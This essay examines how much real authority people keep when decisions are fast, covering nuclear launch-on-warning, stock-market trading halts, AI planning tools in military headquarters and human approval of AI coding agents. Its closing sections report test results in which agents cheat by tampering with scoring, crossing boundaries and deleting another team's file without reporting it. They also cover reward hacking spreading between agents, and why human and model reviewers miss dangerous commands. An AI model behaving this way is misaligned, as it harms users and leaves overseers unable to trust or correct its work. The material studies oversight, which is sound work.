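The United States can already wait to launch most of its nuclear force. An enemy can't easily find submarines on patrol, and bombers can leave their bases with enough warning. Each silo-based missile now carries only one warhead, so losing it matters less. Chambers and colleagues recommend planning to send more submarines to sea and ready more bombers in a crisis, and designing the next land-based missile so that a mobile version remains possible.

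They also give priority to the command network, because a president who expects to lose contact with the forces may want to act while they can still be reached. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of this network, which has an estimated 250 separate systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that the new equipment relies on internet-like networks that may not have been tested for every kind of wartime damage. Knight-Boyle notes that the old network was largely safe from cyberattack because it was not connected to the internet.

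### Giving up the prompt option

A president could give up prompt launch by changing the policy or by "de-alerting" the missiles, altering them so they take hours or days to fire. Chambers and colleagues reject both. They argue that a country with de-alerted missiles would want to make them ready again in a crisis, and that its enemy would then have a reason to strike before they were ready. They also expect the crews to become less skilled. A secret policy change would avoid some of these problems, but an adversary might find out.

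The danger of a race to re-alert is a strong objection to de-alerting, but not to Blair's proposal to eliminate the silo-based missiles, because there would be nothing in the silos to make ready. He would rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for orders, and on command centres that could survive an attack. Chambers and colleagues reply that the silos force an enemy to attack hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles. Without them, a much smaller attack might come close to disarming the United States, especially if the enemy learned to track submarines.

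William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, appears on both sides of this debate. In 2009 he co-chaired a commission that rejected de-alerting and called for more decision time instead, a conclusion the IDA study endorses. In a later book with Tom Collina, he warned that the pressure to launch on warning could force a president into a "dangerous corner".

Blair has the better case on what a president should do after a warning. With submarines at sea, waiting half an hour would lose some weapons but would show whether the attack was real. Whether to keep the silos is harder to decide, because that depends on how much they deter an enemy and how long submarines will stay hidden. Blair's proposal would be safest if the government first made its command network able to survive an attack, as both he and the IDA team recommend.

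American policy is not moving towards removing the silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes the defence act signed on 18 December 2025 as an effort to protect and speed up nuclear modernisation. Most of the bills on launch authority that the Congressional Research Service lists for 2025 and after concern first use. One would restrict it, and another would require the Secretary of Defense to inform Congress before acting on a nuclear launch order if Congress had not declared war.

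Such bills would do little to prevent a launch on a false alarm. That launch would be a first use, but the president would order it believing it was retaliation. To prevent this, a law would have to specify what counts as confirmation of an attack.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. This addresses who is in control, but it doesn't give that person more time. A president who orders a launch after six minutes is still in control, even if he or she has understood little of the situation.

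### A pause approved in advance

Stock exchanges in the United States also have a prepared pause for moments when people may act before they understand what is happening. If the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in shares stops across the country for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

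If the index closed at 3,000 the day before, the thresholds are 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400. Anyone can work them out in advance, and nobody has to judge during a panic whether to pause trading. During the halt, investors can check the news, raise cash and decide whether they still want to sell.

The 7 per cent halt came into effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The times are for New York.

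| Date | Start of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A securities industry working group reviewed the halts in 2021, concluded that they had helped to calm the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. But the group included the exchanges that ran the system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. The further falls on three of the days don't show that the halts failed, since investors with time to think may have decided that shares were worth even less.

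The main argument against such halts is that they can cause the selling they are meant to interrupt. An investor who has to sell today may sell when the index has fallen 6 per cent, for fear of being unable to sell once trading halts at 7. If many people do this, their sales push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set it out in a theoretical model in 1994.

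China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and fell to the second threshold within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Bad economic news may explain some of the selling, but the thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell quickly once trading resumed.

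The American halts of 2020 provide little evidence about the magnet effect. Three of them began within about five minutes of the market's opening, so investors had hardly any time to bring sales forward. The American thresholds are also further apart than China's were. The effect would probably be strongest near a one-day fall of 20 per cent, which halts trading for the rest of the day, but the market has not fallen that far under the present rules.

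A president can't copy this arrangement, because a trading halt stops both buyers and sellers, but an American pause would not stop Russian missiles. The magnet effect does have a close parallel in the argument over de-alerting. If an enemy knows that American missiles will be ready in six hours, it has a reason to attack before then. A pause is safer if nobody gains much by acting just before it starts or ends.

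### What makes it possible to wait

A decision-maker can wait if enough will survive the worst that could happen in the meantime. For a president, this means having submarines at sea. It also means having a successor whom officers can reach and communications that still work after an attack, because surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can order their launch.

A first step that can be reversed also helps. A study for the National Security Council in about 1960 pointed out that bombers, unlike missiles, can turn back after take-off. Reagan's directive likewise called for the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning. Today, however, the bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. Blair estimates that loading them takes 12 to 24 hours, so a president who wanted to send up armed bombers as a precaution would have to start preparing that far ahead.

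Even a reversible step can alarm the other side. Russia's preparations in July 1914 were meant to save time later, but they helped convince Germany that it had to act quickly. The person ordering such a step should ask how it will look to an opponent and whether a less visible step would do. Sending one more submarine to sea may be less alarming than loading weapons onto every bomber.

Finally, the default must not get much worse during the pause, or the decision-maker will have to accept a plan she would otherwise reject. An investor who can't trade for 15 minutes still owns the same shares, although their price may fall when trading resumes. But the brigade commander would have lost her bridge at 6:00. To gain time, she needed a spare set of bridging equipment, or an agreement that the neighbouring brigade would wait until 8:00 if she asked. Her staff could have tried to arrange either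 on the first evening, before choosing a crossing site.

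## AI planning tools in military headquarters

The brigade commander would also have gained time if her staff had written faster. They took two days to produce the plan, and she had half an hour to read it. AI tools can now draft a course of action in less than a minute. If one had drafted the plan for the crossing on the first evening, she might have had two days to examine it. But if the staff had used the tool to produce 300 plans, she might have had no more time to read each of them.

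AI planning tools save the most time in summarising orders from above, formatting plans, generating courses of action and matching weapons to targets. Officers still need time to check the results, settle conflicts between units and decide which risks to accept.

### Software against hurried people

The U.S. Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, held in August, software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Defense Department reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. After two weeks of development, the tools were about as accurate as people.

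Some of the results behind that average were weak. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account than the official one. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The third experiment, in September, compared whole courses of action produced by people and by software. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British personnel worked on invented problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results.

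| | Time to produce courses of action | Share that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool |

The table compares the best tool with typical people, and the Air Force has not given an average for all the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, described other reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had an hour to work and about 20 pages of background to absorb, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Many forgot or misremembered the figures.

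Before the clock started, developers at the company with the 97 per cent tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing text so that their software could read it. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do that work in the first hour, unless the data arrived in a usable form.

DASH is good evidence that software can outperform people working in a hurry outside their own field. It is weaker evidence that software can outperform an experienced staff working on a familiar problem. None of the tools was ready for a real headquarters at the time, but they have had more than a year to improve since then.

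Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model for producing a plan that people can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to one minute would save about 7 per cent. Ohlund's team expects to build software for the other steps too. That would save much more time, but a commander would see less of how the plan was made.

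### A river crossing in a computer game

An older trial shows more clearly what a person does when software writes the plan. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a tool built at the U.S. Army's research laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model. The user enters the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The tool uses these and extracts from Army doctrine to produce courses of action within seconds, each with an order for every friendly unit. The user picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language.

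They tested the tool in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which a task force had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. For each version, they generated five plans and played each one ten times. The best version scored on average 3.4 per cent less than a human expert, who played 15 games.

Friendly forces lost more units under the tool's plans than under the expert's play. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because the tool's units followed one order from start to finish, while the expert could redirect units throughout the game. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, which probably made an unadjusted plan look better than it would against an opponent who reacted.

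Human comments improved the plans, but the same two comments were used every time. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, and the second divided the other forces between two targets. The test therefore shows that the tool could follow good advice, but not whether a commander with five minutes would have thought of any.

The tool's instructions also required it to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. Staff officers normally apply those tests to a draft, but here the tool assessed its own plans. A commander still needs somebody to check those explanations, however confidently they are written. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are mostly out of date, but better models also write more convincing explanations.

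### A brigade that worked out its plans by hand

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI differently during an exercise at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff described the exercise for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say this followed the one-third/two-thirds rule, so the brigade must have had at least 69 hours for each mission.

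When an order came from division, one AI tool picked out the tasks, restrictions and deadlines, and the staff sent the battalions a full warning order within an hour. Another tool drafted the analysis of the mission. The plans officer worked out the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking AI for any.

In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through the chosen plan for 20 minutes while other specialists added details. Software transcribed the talk, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the order in the correct format. If that order took the usual 23 hours, about ten more passed before it was finished, so checking and coordinating the plan apparently took far longer than writing it down.

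The drafts contained wrong unit names, invented control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate movement) and travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, which the captains credit to training and discipline. However, the captains could report only the errors that somebody caught, and an experienced staff in a quiet, well-connected exercise could catch errors more easily than most staffs could in a war.

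The captains think the main benefit was that the commander had more time to understand the problem and decide what risks to accept. This is plausible, since the staff spent less time formatting documents and keeping them consistent. But the captains did not report how many hours the commander gained, and they had no similar brigade without AI for comparison. They also had AI produce awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Finding faults this way helps the commander challenge a weak plan, which is more useful to her than extra text to read.

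### Six plans in an hour

The second DASH experiment produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A commander who needs ten minutes to read a plan can read at most six in an hour.

| Time spent on each plan | Plans examined in an hour | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 10% |
| 10 seconds | 360 | All of them |

The solutions in that experiment were probably much shorter than a brigade's plan, but reviewing 6,000 of them at ten seconds each would still take nearly 17 hours. In ten seconds, a commander can see where a plan crosses the river but can't check whether the fuel will last.

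If there are 300 plans, a staff officer or the software must cut them to six before the commander starts reading. When time is short, the software usually does this by ranking the plans by a score. Real authority then passes to whoever decided how the score works.

Suppose the tool adds each plan's expected casualties to a penalty for every hour the crossing takes, and ranks the plan with the lowest total first. The best northern plan takes three hours, with ten expected casualties, and the best southern plan takes five hours, with four.

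| Penalty for each hour | Northern plan | Southern plan | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | South |
| 4 | 22 | 24 | North |

The ranking changes at a penalty of 3, so whoever sets the penalty is judging whether an hour is worth three casualties. A programmer may have set it to 4 a year earlier without considering this river or this enemy. If the tool has also generated dozens of slightly different northern plans, all six on the commander's screen may cross in the north. She would then have more plans than her own staff gave her, but no more choice about where to cross.

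COA-GPT's scoring rule contained a judgment of this kind. A force gained ten points for each enemy unit it destroyed and lost ten for each unit of its own that was destroyed, so equal losses left the score unchanged. A commander with few reserves would want a different rule, and might then prefer a plan that COA-GPT's rule ranked low.

The commander can regain much of her influence by asking the tool for the best plan under each of several priorities, such as the fastest crossing, the fewest casualties and the largest reserve. Reading those three plans would take half an hour, and comparing them would show her the trade-offs. The tool could also indicate that the best plan depends on whether saving an hour matters more than avoiding three casualties. She would need to ask for this before the tool ranked the plans, because afterwards she would not know what it had left out.

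### Where the saved time goes

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, accepts that AI makes adequate plans quicker and easier to produce. But he worries that the plans' order and balance hide the fact that nobody has decided which aim matters most. He has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation as if it were a decision.

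At Denzel's headquarters, planners used language models to write descriptions of the command's purpose. Each description was sensible but failed somewhere, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. The planners stopped looking for the best description and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Producing many versions with little effort had helped them find the difficult choice. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders several versions together and where each one fails.

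He goes further and argues that better data and better prompts can't solve the problem, because a person in authority has to assert the priorities. In the river example, he is right that no data can show whether an hour is worth three casualties. But a tool can show that the choice of site depends on that judgment, which is what the commander most needs to know. His evidence comes from long-term planning in one headquarters, where the staff had time to notice that the descriptions failed, whereas a staff with two hours might have briefed the first one.

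Denzel and the captains from Fort Polk therefore disagree less than they seem to. The captains' commander gained time because people had settled the plan's main idea before AI wrote it up. A commander gains no time if the headquarters uses the time saved to produce more plans, or if its superiors shorten the deadline in response.

Another argument is that people can't keep up, so human authority has to be built into the system before it runs. Someone who must approve a recommendation every few seconds is in much the same position as a Patriot operator, and has more influence beforehand, when deciding what the software may propose. The captains recommend writing such limits into a unit's standing procedures, which should forbid AI to write the commander's intent or choose the main effort without explicit human validation, and name the officer who checks each type of document.

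A staff can write such limits before it is under pressure, but requiring officers to validate documents doesn't give them time to do it. If four officers check documents and each check takes ten minutes, the headquarters can validate 24 documents an hour. If the software sends them 200 an hour, they will either fall behind or start approving documents without reading them. A useful limit would cap the number of documents the software may submit for approval, as well as require a signature.

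### Whether people check what the machine proposes

All of these arguments depend on how often hurried people accept a bad plan from a machine. The tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. The published results of DASH and the account from Fort Polk report how good the plans were or which mistakes the staff found, but they do not measure automation bias.

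The Air Force reports that operators came to trust the tools more. Henley quotes Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first but found that some of the output was "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Building on a draft is reasonable, but growing trust is useful only if it matches the quality of the particular tool. Operators who learn to rely on a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time could do a lot of harm if they bring the same habits to one that is right 70 per cent of the time.

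Even the better tool makes checking hard to sustain, because a reviewer who approved every plan unread would still be right 97 per cent of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model that would be a reason to examine less, but in war a single bad plan can do great harm.

Officers who are short of time probably miss more faults in AI-drafted plans, as patent examiners did with applications in Frakes and Wasserman's studies. Those applications came from people, so the size of the effect may differ for AI drafts. The direction is probably the same, because faults in a fluent AI draft are hard to find.

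In its next experiment, the Air Force could test at little cost how reading time affects operators' ability to spot faulty plans. It could mix some faulty plans in with the good ones, give some operators two minutes per plan and others 20, and count how many faulty plans each group approves. The results would help commanders decide how much reading time to protect.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

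The United States used AI on a large scale in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the main tool, the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target, with which weapons and from which direction.

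Since late 2024 Maven had also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders could use it to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other suppliers.

Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated under oath that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that people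 would always make the final decision to shoot.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, but this rate does not show how carefully anyone reviewed a given target, because many people can review targets at once. If each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 1,000 hours of work, which ten or eleven people at a time could complete in 96 hours by working around the clock. Analysts had also chosen many of the targets long before the war.

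They also don't show whether the software made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. That was an earlier version of the software in a different kind of war, so the finding is weak evidence about Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children. *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the missile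 was aimed at the school building, not at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

The U.S. government had not directly accepted responsibility when the mission reported in September. According to the television station KEYT, investigators had given their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published them as of 23 October.

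The best-supported explanation is outdated information. The school had once been part of a military base, and KEYT's sources said the military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

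The software's role is much less clear. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that AI helped with the targeting and that a person made the final decision, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry.

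Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the strongest case that the software was not to blame. His sources, who include former military officials, say the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers could examine. They say reviewers would have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster through a simple internet search or by comparing old and new satellite images, which showed added walls and a separate entrance. However, his sources were describing normal procedure, and nobody has publicly shown that officers followed it in this case.

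If he is right about the list, the strike was a prepared option used without proper review. In that case, the analysts who labelled the site years earlier had much of the real authority over the strike. The officer who approved it may have studied the file for an hour and seen the same wrong label. Final human approval protects civilians only if the approver can get information from outside the file.

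Speed could still have contributed. The more targets a headquarters strikes on the first day, the less time its reviewers have to check each photograph for changes such as a new wall. The inquiry, which has not been published, may show how long reviewers spent on Minab and whether Maven's recommendation influenced them, so it is too early to judge whether the software was at fault.

Central Command has since made changes that fit the outdated-records explanation. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Officials say it can't select or remove targets by itself, or correct the military's central databases.

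Flags of this kind could make good use of analysts' limited time. If Maven had flagged 5 per cent of the 13,000 targets, analysts would have had 650 to recheck. At half an hour each, this would have taken under nine hours a day over the 38 days, or about one person's work. Rechecking would help only with errors that leave some trace in another source, and only if an analyst could delay the strike while checking.

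### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or how long a person needs to exercise it. An updated version was due in early September under President Trump's memorandum of June 2026.

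The directive is mainly about weapons that select or engage targets. A planning tool that recommends a target for an officer to approve raises a different problem, because a person already makes the final decision. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI still require such a tool to be traceable, reliable and governable, with people accountable for its use, and lawyers still check targets against the laws of war.

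David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. This distinction is clearer on paper than in practice. When an officer approves one recommendation every ten seconds, the software still counts as support, although it has determined nearly everything.

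Cooper's promise that people will make the final decisions has the same gap. It protects only their formal authority, because an officer who rubber-stamped every target would still be making the final decisions. To protect real authority, a rule would have to cover the conditions of the review. It could limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour, require a recent image and a source outside the targeting database, and let the reviewer postpone a strike without proving that the target is wrong.

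## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

An officer who approves a target on a screen leaves the strike to somebody else, but an AI agent, software that carries out a task over many steps, both works out what to do next and does it. Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to move the customer records to a new database. The agent reads the old files, writes a program to copy them, runs it, finds that 300 records failed to copy, repairs them and deletes the old copy to save space. The manager has formal authority over all of this, but how much she really decides depends on where the agent has to stop and ask, and on what she can learn when it does.

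### Who decides under each kind of approval

She could approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asked before it ran a command or changed a file. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar setting in which it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Approving each action lets the manager refuse any step, but she can't judge from a request to copy table 14 whether copying table by table was a good idea. Unless she knows the system well, she can rarely use her veto with confidence, so the agent has most of the real authority.

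She could also approve a whole plan before the agent starts, when changing the method would waste little work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how people and agents then share the decisions, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with and without formal plans. A model listed the decisions that mattered in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A person who approves a plan therefore tends to decide the aim and leave the method to the agent. The figures depend on the model's reading of the sessions, which may credit a user who types "yes, do that" with the agent's idea.

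Standing lists of allowed and forbidden actions remove the need to ask for approval each time one of those actions comes up. Claude Code has a built-in list of harmless tools, such as those that read or search files, and users can add their own rules. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's network rules for its own staff's agents. The rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

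When a list determines which actions need approval, the real decision is made by whoever wrote the list, perhaps a developer, an administrator or a user in a hurry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered the Python interpreter, which can run almost anything, so a single rule could approve a wide range of actions in advance. Such a rule needs an expiry date, as any other prepared option does.

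Finally, another model can review the agent's actions. Claude Code has done this by default for individual and team customers since August 2026. The reviewer checks the actions that the lists leave open. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines what the first flagged. The agent learns why an action was blocked and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

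OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex. The agent takes routine actions without review inside a "sandbox", a closed-off part of the computer. A second Codex agent judges its requests to go outside the sandbox.

The reviewing model decides each case, but it applies a policy that the developer wrote and the customer may have changed. Anthropic supplies more than 20 rules about what to block. The user also has some influence, because the reviewer compares each action with her original request. If that request was vague, such as "sort out the database", the reviewer has to decide what she meant.

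### Ten thousand agents asking for permission

A person can answer one agent's requests, but some projects now use thousands of agents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the company's figures of about 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If each agent had asked for one approval an hour and a person had spent 30 seconds on each, there would have been 880,000 requests, which would have taken about 7,300 hours to read. The hourly rate and the 30 seconds are assumptions, chosen to show the scale. The table compares this arrangement with others for the same project.

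| What people approve | Approvals | Reading time | People reading at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per agent per hour, 30 seconds each | 880,000 | 7,333 hours | 83 |
| One request in 100, after a model has settled the rest, 30 seconds each | 8,800 | 73 hours | 1 |
| The same requests, 10 minutes each | 8,800 | 1,467 hours | 17 |
| One plan a day for each team of 100 agents, 20 minutes each | 400 | 133 hours | 1 or 2 |

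In the first row, 83 people would have to be reading at all times, or about 250 people working eight-hour shifts. The rate of one request an hour may also be too low, since each user message in Anthropic's sessions set off about ten actions on average. If every agent had asked ten times an hour, the project would have needed 833 people reading at all times.

In thirty seconds, a person can read a command but can rarely find out what it would delete. The third row allows ten minutes for that, which is feasible only because the reviewing model has already decided 99 of every 100 requests. Most of the real authority therefore lies with that model and the people who wrote its policy.

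Mathematics is an easy case because people can check a finished proof without having approved the steps that led to it. They would need to approve only actions that affect something besides the proof, such as taking computing power from another team or sending data outside the company. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital takes many more actions that people cannot put right by checking them later.

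Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm always does best with enough subordinates to overload their superior somewhat, because people work harder when she rarely overrules them. This argument probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which have no obvious reason to work harder when nobody reads their work. A manager who adds more agents than she can follow therefore gets their extra output, but probably not more initiative from each one.

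### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. Even a careful reviewer could approve nearly everything, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's reviewing model wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions in one test, yet it stopped 83 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

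Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic gave the same commands to its reviewing model. The following results are derived from its published totals.

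| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the model caught 89 per cent. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they handled more requests, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Sending people fewer requests should therefore help, but even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

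The testers had nothing to lose if a command did damage, and a developer looking after a live customer database may well read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic reviewer works better than approval by its customers. It has some evidence from real use: among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

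Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. This suggests that they think about plans and have opinions about them. But a user may reject a plan over a matter of taste or because she has changed her mind about the task, so the higher rate doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study but no flawed plans, so nobody can yet compare how well users catch each.

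*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users more often let Claude run without approving anything by hand, but also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for less experienced users. A turn is one message from the user and the work that follows, and a typical session has about four. If interruptions are independent of each other, the share of four-turn sessions with at least one interruption rises from about 19 to 31 per cent.

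These users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, although some may only have switched off a default setting that annoyed them. Interrupting the agent is better evidence of real authority than clicking "approve", because the user must have noticed something first. But interrupting protects her only while she is watching and can still undo what the agent has done. The shop manager might catch a bad copy in time, but probably not the deletion of the old database.

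### What unread approvals could let through

The harm from unread approvals depends on what the agents would do if nobody looked. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

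| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Cheats in 1,000 unread tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

The rates come from test scenarios, so the last column is only an illustration. Everyday tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat, and many cheats would do little harm. But the models differ so much that the person who chose the model, perhaps in a purchasing department, may have more influence over the results than the person who approves the work. A reviewer who caught nine out of ten of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheats would still let through 63 in 1,000, nearly eight times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra would produce with no reviewer.

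The last column also treats each task as separate, but agents in a team can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

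A reviewer who rejects a bad piece of work in such a team therefore also needs to remove it from the shared record and find out which agents have already read it. Even that may not be enough. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Replacing the exposed agents with fresh ones would probably be safer. However, cheating was easy in these experiments, and an ordinary project may give agents less to copy.

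### Telling approval from rubber-stamping

Counting rejections doesn't show how many flawed plans were approved, though many organisations would use the count to check whether their approvals mean anything. Suppose the shop's agents submit 1,000 plans in a year, 50 of them are flawed, and the manager rejects ten. If all ten were flawed, she caught a fifth of the flawed plans. About 4 per cent of the plans she approved were still flawed, compared with 5 per cent of those submitted. If half of her rejections were mistakes, she caught only a tenth of the flawed plans.

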